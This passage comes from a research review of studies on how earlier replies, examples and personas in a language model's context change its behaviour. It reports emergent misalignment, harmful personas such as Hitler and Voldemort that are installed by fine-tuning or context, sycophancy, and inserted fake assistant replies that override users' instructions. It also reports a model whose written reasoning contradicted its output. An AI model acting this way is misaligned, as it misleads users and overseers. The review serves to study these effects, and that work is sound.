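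To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that did not say whether the call had worked. The presence of the call alone accounted for 83% of the effect. An instruction not to repeat the call didn't make repetition less likely, but replacing the call with a description of the failure, which kept the information and left nothing to copy, removed 76% of the effect. Copying became weaker as the models got larger, so the figures may not hold for the models that Camassa and Shiller tested. But larger models can show a similar tendency. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) reports that agents imitated their own earlier responses across eight environments, and did so more strongly when the context was longer.

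### Telling the model that the replies are not its own

According to the Bayesian account, earlier replies act as evidence about the speaker, so a model should give them little weight when told that an experimenter wrote them. Camassa and Shiller tested this in the neutral condition by warning the model that they would hardcode some of the assistant's answers and telling it to follow the instruction once the hardcoding stopped.

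Five of six models followed the instruction more often when a warning explained where the inserted replies came from. Gemma-3 12B rose from 14% to 54%, Gemma-3 27B from 8% to 35%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash only from 7% to 11%. The inserted replies therefore kept much of their effect on some models despite the warning. Copying would explain this more easily than the models inferring something about the speaker, although they may have failed to use the warning.

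Llama 3.3 70B fell from 100% to 52%. The researchers attribute this to noise from having only 15 trials for each value of N, but the average covers many values of N, and chance is unlikely to explain a 48-point drop. The warning names the unwanted output, which may have made that output more likely. Because of this one model, the average gain of 8 points is not statistically significant.

### Reasoning before the answer

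Two of the models can write out their reasoning before they reply, and both followed the instruction far more often when they did.

| Model | Fixed outputs: without reasoning / with reasoning | Full-length replies: without reasoning / with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 17% / 64% | 57% / 92% |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% / 68% | 4% / 60% |

The paper's figures for GPT-5.2 are inconsistent. Its fixed-output average without reasoning is 17% here but 10% in the main results, and an appendix on temperature gives 53% for the version with reasoning. The paper explains neither difference. Reasoning raises the rate by at least 36 percentage points whichever figures one uses.

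Reasoning did not always lead to the instructed reply. Camassa and Shiller give three examples from Hermes-4 70B. In one, the instruction was to output "USA" and the inserted replies were "EU". The model reasoned that the earlier replies conflicted with the instruction and were a mistake, and that every answer from then on should be "USA". It then output "EU", so a user who read only the reasoning would have predicted the wrong output.

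In the other two examples, by contrast, the model's reasoning led it to depart from the instruction. After 43 French translations, the model considered its instruction to translate into Russian and concluded that the user had probably meant French. In the third example, the instruction was to say "I hate being helpful". The model speculated that its programming prevented negative statements, since all the earlier replies had been positive, and repeated the positive sentence. The paper doesn't report how often each kind of failure occurred.

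Following the pattern may not always be an error. A person who has received 43 French translations without complaining may well want French. However, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives user messages authority over the model's behaviour and gives assistant messages none. By that standard, GPT-5.2 should have kept answering "USA". OpenAI acknowledges in the same document that its production models do not yet fully follow the spec.

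### Which stage of training helps

The intermediate versions of the OLMo models are public, so researchers can compare training stages. Camassa and Shiller tested OLMo 3.1 32B after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training with DPO, and after a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that can be checked automatically.

Preference training made the largest difference. With fixed outputs, the fine-tuned version followed the instruction 43% of the time after one contrary reply, and never after three. Preference training raised the rate after one reply to 85%, but it still fell to zero by 16 replies. With full-length replies, preference training raised the rate after one reply from 30% to 94%, but moved the 50% point only from one reply to three. The final stage of reinforcement learning had no further effect.

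The benefit may come from OLMo's particular data and not from preference training in general. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the preference data for OLMo 3 included 10,000 pairs based on multi-turn conversations. If the 32-billion-parameter version used similar data, those pairs could have taught it to keep following an earlier instruction. Comparing versions trained with and without the pairs would show whether they did. The same paper reports that preference training more than doubled how often the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 agreed with users sycophantically. Preference training can thus make a model better at resisting a pattern of earlier replies while making it, or a smaller model in the same family, more sycophantic.

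A tendency to repeat earlier answers can appear in some models before any of these stages, so post-training has to counter it. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gave OLMo 3 models examples that all had the same answer, followed by a question with a different one. Throughout pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter model scored close to 0% on a letter-counting task because it kept giving the repeated answer. The 32-billion-parameter model did the tasks more often, but it sometimes lost the ability abruptly during pretraining.

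Post-training can also help a model resist the pattern of earlier replies. After fifty contrary replies with fixed outputs, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters followed the instruction 49% of the time, while Llama 3.3, which is the same size, followed it 95% of the time. Camassa and Shiller attribute the improvement to more advanced instruction tuning.

### From fixed phrases to trained behaviour

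These experiments set two parts of the context, the instruction and the inserted replies, against each other, rather than setting the context directly against a model's default behaviour. Asked for the chemical symbol for gold, a model would normally answer "Au", which neither the instruction nor the inserted replies call for. Training still has an influence, because it affects how much weight the model gives to instructions and which sentences it prefers. The 50% points are not crossover counts for a trained behaviour, because an explicit instruction opposed the examples throughout.

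In the flattery example, a user might write "Do not flatter me" in a conversation where the assistant has already praised several weak poems. Training and the earlier replies would both favour praise, as they both favoured "I love being helpful" when Opus 4.6 had instructions to say the opposite. The assistant could therefore stop following the instruction sooner than the average results suggest. But praise for different poems would vary in its wording, which should make the pattern easier to resist than a repeated phrase.

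The setting is also artificial, as Camassa and Shiller acknowledge. Few users would keep asking questions after getting "EU" as the answer to the first ten. Developers have since released successors to several of the 13 models, and no independent replication seems to have appeared by October 2026.

In the closest later experiment, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026, *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*) told one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to interpret one word as another, such as "letter" as "mouse". They then gave it an unfinished sentence such as "The cat chased the tiny gray". Across 870 word pairs, the instruction raised the average probability of the substituted word ("letter" here) from 0% to 59%. When they added one ordinary sentence about a mouse eating crumbs before the unfinished one, "mouse" again became more likely than "letter". Without the instruction,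 the added sentence had little effect.

A single contrary example can therefore reverse an instruction even if the example isn't in an assistant turn and isn't repeated. The study also includes a kind of control that Camassa and Shiller's lacks. When the added sentence used the words as the instruction required, the instruction kept almost all of its effect, so the extra text and greater distance alone did little to weaken it. That result comes from one sentence and one model and may not hold for an instruction followed by fifty replies.

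## Can text in the context undo a persona installed by fine-tuning?

Text in the context can partly undo a persona installed by fine-tuning, but it has less effect the longer the fine-tuning lasts. In the most direct experiment, adding answers in the voice of an ordinary AI assistant to the context restored about two-thirds of the alignment a model had lost after two rounds of fine-tuning, but only about a seventh after five rounds. Context can also install a persona without training, although the result often looks more like role-play than a lasting change.

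### Opposing a fine-tuned persona

Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 biographical questions with first-person answers that were true of Adolf Hitler. The answers gave harmless details, such as his birthplace and favourite music, and no single one identified him. The researchers trained the model for five epochs (passes through the training data) and tested versions from different epochs.

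They measured identity as the share of answers that matched Hitler on five biographical questions, such as the model's name and year of birth. They measured alignment by scoring answers from 0 to 100 on five unrelated questions, including what the model would do as ruler of the world and what it thought about men and women. They asked each question 20 times in separate conversations, and another model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the replies.

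The researchers then added opposing examples to the context, in which an ordinary assistant answered the same kind of personal question. For example, when asked about wearing glasses, the assistant replied that an AI has no physical form and so doesn't wear any.

After two epochs of fine-tuning, the model answered as Hitler 71% of the time without opposing examples in its context. Adding the examples recovered 68% of the alignment gap, which is presumably the difference between the original model's score and the fine-tuned model's. After five epochs, the model answered as Hitler 99% of the time without the examples, and adding them recovered 14% of the gap. If the original model scored 90 and the fine-tuned model scored 50 (invented numbers), recovering 68% of the gap would raise the score to about 77, and recovering 14% would raise it to about 56.

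The model is unlikely to have recovered at epoch 2 just by copying, because a reply about glasses contains no opinion about men and women for it to repeat. But the experiment doesn't show which property of the replies mattered, since "As an AI, I don't have a physical form" is both a statement the model makes about itself and an example of how an assistant answers a personal question.

In the versions from epochs 1 and 2, four or eight opposing examples raised the probability that the model would answer as Hitler. Berczi and colleagues think this happened because a list of short personal questions and answers resembled the fine-tuning data. If so, the format of the examples was evidence for the persona, and it took more examples for their opposing content to outweigh it.

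### Why more training made the persona harder to reverse

Berczi and colleagues interpret the result with the log-odds formula for demonstrations. In their view, fine-tuning raises the persona's prior, and text in the context adds evidence on the same scale. An identity rate of 71% corresponds to log-odds of 0.90, and 99% to 4.60. By epoch 5, the opposing examples therefore had to supply about five times as much evidence to bring the persona's probability down to 50%.

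A rough calculation suggests a stronger prior could explain most of the difference. Suppose alignment recovers in proportion to the fall in the identity rate. The 68% recovery at epoch 2 would then mean that the identity rate fell from 71% to about 23%, a change of −2.12 in log-odds. The same change at epoch 5 would lower the rate only from 99% to 92% and recover about 7% of the gap. The observed recovery was 14%, but the prediction depends heavily on the starting rate. If the true rate were 98%, the predicted recovery would be 13%, and a sample of 100 answers can't reliably distinguish 98% from 99%. These figures therefore give no reason to think that longer training also made the model less responsive to its context.

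However, the assumption of proportional recovery is crude, and the experiment covers one model and one persona, with another model as the only grader. The post also doesn't describe a control in which the model read equally long answers about something else, so it is hard to tell how much of the recovery came from the content of the opposing answers and how much from the presence of ordinary, harmless text.

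The full paper the team announced appears to be the one by Kim, Berczi and Ududec, which covers nine personas and thirteen models. Its abstract describes personas that come from context alone and doesn't mention reversing a fine-tuned one, so the evidence on reversal still comes from the original post.

Further training may reverse a trained persona more thoroughly than context does. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2026) studies models that became broadly harmful after fine-tuning on narrow data, an effect called emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning such a model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its alignment. The harmful training data differed from the Hitler biography, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a persona can persist despite opposing text in the context and still be easy to remove with further training.

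### Installing a persona with context alone

Berczi and colleagues also tested the reverse, putting the biographical answers in the context of models that had no such fine-tuning. Llama 3.3 70B answered as Hitler half the time after about six examples, and its identity rate followed the S-shaped curve that the log-odds formula predicts.

Its alignment score also fell, but the post gives different figures for the drop. The summary gives a fall from about 92 to about 53, while the main text gives a score of only 20 to 30 after 32 examples. On a wider set of 38 questions, the score fell less, from about 91 to 74, partly because the persona had little effect on questions about AI and society. GPT-4.1 also took on the identity, levelling off at about 90%, but its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80.

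Kim and colleagues report that, across nine personas and thirteen models, adoption of the persona's identity passed 50% after 3 to 10 facts. Harmless personas reached full adoption with almost no misalignment, while harmful ones expressed their characteristic views on unrelated questions up to 80% of the time. Whether long personal context makes a model misaligned therefore depends on whom it describes. The researchers could also confine a persona to questions that carried a formatting marker, using either examples or fine-tuning.

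In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues independently found that narrow examples in the context led models from four families (Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen) to give misaligned replies to harmless questions on other subjects.

Berczi and colleagues found essentially no change of persona when they used up to 90 examples about German cities, Israeli dishes or the names of birds. They suggest that a shift requires a coherent character that the model learned during pretraining. Many different speakers could produce a list of dishes, so it provides little evidence for any one of them.

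But this doesn't fully explain the bird names. In an earlier study, fine-tuning a model on old-fashioned bird names led it to answer as if it were in the nineteenth century, and even to say that the United States had 38 states. So the model could produce a character that fit the names, and fine-tuning evoked it when examples in the context did not. Either fine-tuning extracts more evidence from the same data, or it changes something that context can't.

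### Is a persona from context only role-play?

A reader of the post tried to repeat the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B and got replies that discussed the person in the examples rather than answering as that person. One reply said the user seemed to be compiling someone's biography. The reader suspected that the model was following an implied instruction to play a part, and that the experiment therefore revealed little about how models select a persona. Unlike Kim and colleagues, who used ordinary conversational turns, the reader had put all the examples in a single user message, which may have made such replies more likely.

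Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen the same behaviour and agreed that a persona induced by examples is largely role-play. They still consider it a form of persona selection, because many models adopt the character's typical behaviour as well as its name. They added that, in early experiments, fine-tuned personas were more fully "realised", a term they take from the philosopher David Chalmers for a persona that a model has rather than just acts out.

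The objection also applies to the reversal experiment. A fine-tuned model that reads assistant-like answers might infer that the user wants it to play an assistant. Its alignment score would improve, but the trained persona could return as soon as the examples were gone. The persona could also return on the Bayesian account, since the weights don't change. The two accounts differ over how much changes within the conversation, for example whether the examples affect the model's values or only its manner.

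In June 2026 the team released *Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a set of 30 test items that separates these effects. One score measures how firmly a model keeps to a persona, and another how far the persona moves its behaviour towards harm. In the main comparison, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 the persona of Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels, using examples, a two-sentence system prompt, ordinary fine-tuning, or fine-tuning tied to a formatting marker.

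All four versions introduced themselves as Voldemort. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version with examples in its context refused, while the other three gave advice. Examples also changed GPT-4.1's behaviour very little across the harm-related items. This fits the earlier result that GPT-4.1's alignment fell only modestly, and it shows that a model's answer to "Who are you?" is a poor predictor of its behaviour.

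However, the system prompt matched or exceeded ordinary fine-tuning on every measure of identity for both Voldemort and Stalin, although fine-tuning led to more harmful behaviour on a few items. A description in the context can therefore instil a persona as effectively as training on examples, at least in a model that readily takes on personas.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was much more resistant. With a system prompt for Voldemort, it scored 0.35 for depth of persona on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.96 for Llama 3.3 70B. It rarely refused the questions about identity, but it often kept answering as an assistant. The researchers think Anthropic's training of Claude's character is a likely reason.

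The scores also depend on how the questions are worded. When the researchers replaced a leading question with an open one, the rate at which the model fine-tuned as Voldemort explained away its modern knowledge in character fell from 0.94 to 0.55. They used open questions for their main results, but most of the scores come from only eight samples per item.

### What the model represents as true

If a persona is only role-play, a model playing Charles Darwin should assert Darwin's mistakes while still representing them as false. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tests this with truth probes, which are simple classifiers that use the model's activations at the end of a statement to score it as true or false. The researchers trained the probes on 800 true and 800 false statements.

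The study used 15 personas, ten of them historical figures and five general types, such as an Athenian chronicler. For each one, the researchers compared two sets of statements that are false by modern standards, one that the persona would have believed and one that it would have rejected. Darwin, for instance, would have accepted that a substance called the luminiferous aether carries light, but not that the Sun orbits the Earth. Because both sets are false, any difference between them should reflect the persona's beliefs and not the truth of the statements.

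The researchers induced the personas in four ways: a detailed system prompt, up to 32 biographical examples, supervised fine-tuning on 300 answers in character, and a longer procedure called open character training. This procedure uses DPO to train a model towards a written account of the character, then fine-tunes it on self-descriptions in the character's voice. For comparison, the researchers tested emergently misaligned models, which they had fine-tuned on bad medical advice.

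Two further tests measured behaviour. In one, the researchers inserted a false claim as the model's own reply and then challenged the model with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the other, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B after each of the three kinds of training. On the probe's scale, 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 is the average score of true ones.

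| Training | Rise in the probe's score for false claims | Defended the claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 34.5% |
| Open character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Fine-tuning on in-character answers hardly changed what the probe scored as true, although the model identified as the persona 98% of the time. The other two kinds of training had more effect on both the probe's scores and how often the model stood by its claims.

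The figures in the first column are only roughly comparable. The emergent misalignment figure comes from statements that deny or praise historical atrocities, not from outdated science. The paper reports the open character training figure elsewhere as the difference between the two sets of false statements at an earlier layer. At a later layer, the difference was 0.20.

The system prompt and the examples, which left the model's weights unchanged, led it to defend false claims even less often than fine-tuning did. They had a small, selective effect on the probe. With every method, scores fell less for claims the persona would believe than for claims it would reject. On the probe's raw scale, this gap was 0.86 for the system prompt, 0.46 for 32 examples and 0.93 for fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models also had the persona's system prompt during the test, so the 300 training examples seem to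 have added little to the prompt's effect.

The figure for examples may be lower partly because the models did not fully adopt the persona. With 32 examples, they identified as the persona only 50% of the time on average. The rate was 80% to 100% for well-known figures and zero for some obscure ones, which suggests that the low crossover counts for Hitler depend on his fame.

Some of the examples' effect wasn't specific to the persona either. Sturgeon and colleagues write in their main text that control texts did not reproduce the gap, but their appendix qualifies this. At an earlier layer of Llama, the gap was 0.88 with matching biographical facts, 0.67 with facts about other historical people, and about 0.35 with neutral encyclopaedia-style facts. The controls produced no positive gap only in the smaller model, Qwen 3 8B. Most of the shift in Llama may therefore have come from reading about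 the past in general.

The personas' modesty may explain part of the challenge test's result, but not all of it. In one conversation, the fine-tuned Darwin asserted that the aether exists and, when challenged, replied in character that he was no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty. The real Darwin might have said much the same, and the prompt used to generate the training data described him as modest and willing to admit uncertainty. But among the claims that their era accepted, the fine-tuned personas defended the true ones 65% of the time and the false ones 14% of the time, so the model's knowledge of the facts still influenced which claims they gave up.

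The probes may also measure something other than belief, such as how plausible or familiar a statement sounds. Their scores only weakly predicted whether the fine-tuned models would defend a claim, with a correlation of 0.21. The models defended about 7% of claims that scored one standard deviation below average and 27% of those that scored one standard deviation above.

These results suggest that the effect of opposing text depends on which part of a persona it targets. One sceptical sentence from a user made the fine-tuned characters abandon most of their false claims, but they often stayed in character. After open character training, the same sentence failed more often than it succeeded. No one appears to have used truth probes on the GPT-4.1 versions from the reversal experiment, and outside researchers can't do so because OpenAI hasn't released the model's weights. It is therefore unclear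 whether the persona at epoch 5 had changed what the model represented as true or had only become its most probable way of answering.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues propose that fine-tuning and context both change which character a model simulates. In their persona selection model, each reply is evidence about the character who would give it. Fine-tuning on a reply makes characters who would give it more probable in later conversations, and a reply in the context makes them more probable in the current one. As support, they cite Chen and colleagues, who found directions in models' activations for traits such as sycophancy. Training data, system prompts and examples in the context could all move a model along the same directions.

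This account also explains why fine-tuning on the same code can have different effects. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it broadly harmful, since someone who secretly inserts security flaws is likely to be malicious or careless. If the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the broad harm doesn't appear, because writing that code on request isn't evidence of bad character.

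Several findings on personas fit this account. Facts about a person's birthplace and musical taste changed a model's opinions on unrelated subjects, which would happen if those facts made a whole character more probable. The change was harmful only when the character was harmful. Opposing examples had less effect after more training, as we would expect if examples and training both count as evidence towards the same total.

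The truth probe results fit less well with the idea that fine-tuning only selects among characters the model already contains. After fine-tuning on in-character answers, the direction in the activations that separated true statements from false ones hardly moved, with a cosine similarity to the original of about 0.97 (1 means no change). After emergent misalignment, the similarity was about 0.58. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects an existing character, whereas emergent misalignment partly changes the model's view of the world.

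Marks and colleagues think the strictest version of the idea, that fine-tuning only updates the probabilities of different characters, is somewhat too strong for the evidence. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour personas explain. If training can also change the knowledge and associations that all the characters share, text in the context might bring back the assistant's name and manner without restoring everything that fine-tuning changed.

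## How strongly do a model's own earlier replies influence it?

A model's earlier replies can change its later ones considerably. Many don't affect the outcome, though, and of those that do, some help and others do harm. Models tend to repeat refusals and sycophantic answers more than false claims, and models that answer without reasoning make more mistakes after reading their own mistakes. This matters for self-statements because they usually appear in assistant turns, but it is unproven that words in an assistant turn influence a model more because the model wrote them.

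### Replacing earlier replies with "Acknowledged"

Models do worse when a user reveals the details of a task a few at a time than all at once. Their own earlier replies may partly cause this, for example if a model answers too soon and then sticks to a wrong assumption. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* by replaying finished conversations. They kept the user's messages, replaced each earlier reply with "Acknowledged", and had the same model write a new final reply.

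The study used 627 tasks of six kinds: function calls, programming, database queries, mathematics, descriptions of data tables, and summaries. The five models were GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B. Removing the models' earlier replies raised the average score over 2,973 conversations from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1, a gain of 0.027. Revealing the details gradually had lowered scores by about 0.19 on average, so removing the replies recovered only about a seventh of the loss.

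The small average combines larger gains and losses. Scores rose by 0.223 for function calls and fell by 0.133 for programming, perhaps because an early draft of a program is useful to build on. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.149, while the other four models' scores rose. Among the 1,924 conversations with tasks graded simply as right or wrong, the replacement changed about a quarter of the outcomes. It turned 303 of 595 failures (50.9%) into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes (14.7%) into failures.

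Some of them might have changed anyway, because temperature zero did not make the models fully repeatable. Later in the study, the researchers ran 60 single-reply replacements that had shown large effects three times each, and only 43 had the same kind of effect every time. Some of the harm could also come from the placeholder "Acknowledged" rather than from the loss of the original replies, because models readily continue a row of identical short replies, as the experiments with "USA" and "EU" showed.

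Replacing a long reply with one word also shortens the context, which could help by itself. To check this, Li and colleagues repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original. On 264 conversations, the short replacement raised the score by 0.069 and the length-matched one by 0.068. The margin of error on the difference is about ±0.04, so length may have some effect, but it doesn't appear to explain most of the gain. Both gains exceed the overall 0.027 because they come from a different sample, so only the comparison between them is informative.

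### One reply at a time

The researchers next tested which replies mattered. They chose 237 conversations in which a model had done clearly worse than when it received all the details at once. They replaced one earlier reply at a time and had the model write all the later ones again. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. On average, 57.6% of individual replacements left the score unchanged, 31.5% raised it and 10.8% lowered it.

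The 63.7% can't be read as the share of failures caused by a single bad reply, because some conversations would improve by chance. The researchers made about six replacements per conversation, and if each had a 10% chance of succeeding by luck, 47% of the conversations would improve at least once. They also selected conversations that had gone badly, which makes replacement look more beneficial than it would be in ordinary conversations, because a task scored as simply wrong can't get any worse. All the harmful replacements must therefore come from the two kinds of task with graded scores.

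A reply's distance from the end of the conversation had almost no correlation with its effect (−0.005). An early reply could matter as much as a recent one, probably because these tasks build up over several turns and a wrong assumption can arise at any turn.

The replay also keeps the user's messages fixed. In a real conversation, a user who got "Acknowledged" instead of an answer would probably have replied differently. The results therefore describe how the model reacts to its own history, without the user's reactions to the changed replies.

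### Carry-over of refusal, sycophancy and false claims

The replay experiments measured success on tasks, whereas *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) measured whether false claims, refusals and sycophancy persist from one reply to the next. In the sycophancy tests, the user either proposed a correct answer while claiming to be usually wrong, or proposed a wrong answer while claiming expertise. A sycophantic model doubts the correct answer in the first case and accepts the wrong one in the second. This is close to flattery but differs from praising a weak poem.

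The researchers ran 100 conversations of 20 turns for each model and set of questions, using Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS 20B. They ordered the questions so that each resembled the one before. Their measure of persistence adds two probabilities:

persistence = P(behaviour | behaviour in the previous reply) + P(no behaviour | no behaviour in the previous reply).

If the previous reply made no difference, the two probabilities would be p and 1 − p, and the sum would be 1. Anything above 1 is the amount by which the previous reply raises the probability of the behaviour:

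persistence − 1 = P(behaviour | behaviour before) − P(behaviour | no behaviour before).

On SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, the models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time after any other reply. The difference is 57 percentage points, so persistence is 1.57. The table gives the results for three versions of the test.

| Behaviour | Similar questions in a row (three models) | Shuffled questions (three models) | Same question after different replies (Llama 3.1 8B) |
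|---|---|---|---|
| False claims, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| False claims, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy, user doubts a correct answer | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy, user insists on a wrong answer | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |

The first column probably overstates the influence of the previous reply, because a model is likely to refuse two similar requests for dangerous information in a row even if it can't see the first exchange when it answers the second. When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions, average persistence fell from 1.31 to 1.06. They conclude that carry-over depends on a coherent topic, but persistence would also fall if the similarity of the questions had produced most of it.

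The last column deals with part of this problem by holding the question fixed. The researchers cut the pool to 200 questions so that the same question came up in many conversations, then compared the model's answers to it after replies that did and didn't show the behaviour. The previous reply made a difference of 13 to 20 points for sycophancy, 5 to 17 for refusal, and 3 for false claims. False claims still show the smallest effect, but the effects are much smaller than for similar questions in a row. The paper gives no margins of error for this test, so the smallest differences may be chance. The sums in the table come from two rows of probabilities whose labels look swapped in the paper, but this doesn't affect the sums.

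Even here, the previous question varied along with the previous reply. A borderline request may look more suspicious after a request that the model had good reason to refuse, regardless of any effect of the refusal itself. The researchers acknowledge that they have not strictly demonstrated causation. An experimenter could do so by inserting either a refusal or a helpful answer after the same earlier question.

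Simhi and colleagues suggest that refusal carries over more because the network represents it more distinctly. The angle between the average activations for refusing and not refusing was 34 to 67 degrees, depending on the model and the question set, compared with 6 to 14 degrees for false and correct answers. However, shuffling the questions nearly eliminated carry-over while hardly changing these angles, so a wide angle can't be enough to cause it. Wording may also matter, because models refuse in a few stock phrases that are easy to copy, whereas each false claim is different.

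The influence of a reply also fades over later turns. If each reply depended only on the one before it, a difference of 0.17 would shrink to 0.17², or about 3 percentage points, after two turns and to about half a point after three. The actual decline is probably a little slower, because the researchers found small additional effects from replies two and three turns back. Distance hardly mattered in the replay study, where earlier drafts stayed relevant until the end of the task. A refusal has little bearing on a later, unrelated question.

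GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had persistence of 1.23 and 1.40 when the user doubted a correct answer, but only 1.05 and 0.99 when the user insisted on a wrong one. These figures come from similar questions asked in a row, so they too may partly reflect the questions. The researchers did not test refusal in these two models because external filters can block unsafe requests.

### Errors that lead to more errors

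False claims carried over only weakly from one quiz question to the next, but errors can have a strong effect when a model performs the same operation many times. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each. In every turn the user named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in the main test, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

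Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the conversation went on. The researchers scored a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so an earlier error did not by itself make later turns count as wrong. The decline may have occurred because the context was longer or because it contained the model's own mistakes. The researchers call the second effect self-conditioning.

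To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues wrote the model's earlier replies themselves and varied the share that contained a wrong total. They then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier totals were correct, accuracy was lower than at the first turn, and this drop had to come from length. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong totals rose, and the errors were responsible for this because the number of turns was the same.

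After an error-free history, the larger models Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 235B were still almost perfect at turn 100, so length alone hardly affected them. But they too became less accurate as the share of errors rose. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at continuing whatever their context contains, including a pattern of mistakes. On the Bayesian account, each wrong total would be a demonstration of careless arithmetic, and a larger model might extract more evidence from it.

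Qwen3 models that reason before they answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons, but the experiments don't show which is correct. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to complete the task correctly instead of producing the likeliest continuation. The software also deletes their earlier reasoning from the context, so they may approach each turn more independently. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models did not refer to their previous answers.

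Prompting ordinary models to think step by step did not stop errors in the context from lowering accuracy. Telling Gemma 3 models to recheck their earlier totals helped at first, but the extra text filled the context window sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. Deleting all but the most recent turns worked better. The model needs only the latest total in this task, but deleting earlier turns would remove useful information from many real conversations.

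A model can also carry an error forward without becoming more error-prone. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), Qwen3-8B processed a series of records and numbered each one. After at least 100 records, Serval added 10 to the number in the model's latest reply. In all 20 runs, the model was still counting from the altered number 16 to 20 steps later, adding 1 correctly each time.

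In another 20 runs, Serval made the same change but put the true count before each later message. The model returned to the correct count within two steps in every run. A clear statement from outside can therefore override what the model's own reply says, at least if the statement gives the exact number and the experimenter repeats it at every step.

### Whether it matters who wrote the words

In most of these experiments, the text that influenced the model appeared only in assistant turns, so the results can't show whether the same words would have had less influence in a user's message.

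Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, studied how firmly a model holds to an earlier answer it can see. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city, gave it advice attributed to a fictional second model, and then asked for a final answer. The second prompt either showed the first answer in the model's own turn or replaced it with "xx". The model changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when the answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. When the advice opposed the first answer, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%.

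Seeing its first answer raised Gemma's confidence in that answer by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though it provided no new information about the city. This comparison can't show that authorship was the reason, because hiding the answer removed both the words and the sign that they were Gemma's own. Gemma also hardly ever changed its answer when the researchers hid the first answer but the second model recommended the same one. That recommendation came with a stated accuracy, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of authorship either.

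When the researchers asked which of two numbers was even and inserted a wrong answer as the model's first reply, the model changed that answer 74.5% of the time. It changed its own correct answers only 8.8% of the time. An earlier answer may therefore have the most influence when the model has little other information about the question, as with the latitude of an obscure town.

Jeripity Venkata's comparison of assistant turns with user reminders and Camassa and Shiller's warning about inserted replies both suggest that authorship has some influence, but neither separates its effect from other factors.

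In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of placement directly by putting 150 short texts in an assistant, user or system message of otherwise identical conversations. The models had not written the texts, and only the label on the message differed. In 13 of 25 open models, the activations for the assistant version differed clearly from those for the other two. In the other 12, they differed no more than the activations for the user and system versions differed from each other.

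Seven of the 13 models could also identify who had written the message. For example, Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for text in an assistant turn and at most 0.07 for text elsewhere. This recognition can depend on small formatting details. With reasoning turned off, the probability fell from 0.79 to 0.10 when the researchers removed an empty reasoning block that the software adds to the model's earlier turns.

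The label changed what some models did, even when nobody asked about authorship. In a guessing game, one message announced that its writer had chosen a secret number. These models tended to act as the player who had chosen the number when the message was in an assistant turn, and to guess when it was in a user turn. Li and colleagues could shift which role the models took by editing the few directions in the activations that carried the label. But when a question didn't depend on who wrote the message, such as what its last number was, the models they edited answered correctly at least 93% of the time, whichever turn the message was in.

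Many models can therefore tell their own turns from other text and use the distinction when a task requires it. The study did not test whether behaviour carries over more strongly from an assistant turn. Its main texts were neutral descriptions without first-person statements, and it included no quoted documents.

A direct test would place the same refusal, or the same candid criticism of a poem, in an assistant turn, a user turn and a quoted document, and compare the model's later replies. None of the studies described here ran this test. If authorship matters, the effect should be larger in the 13 models that mark their own turns than in the 12 that don't.

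### Replies that act and replies that describe

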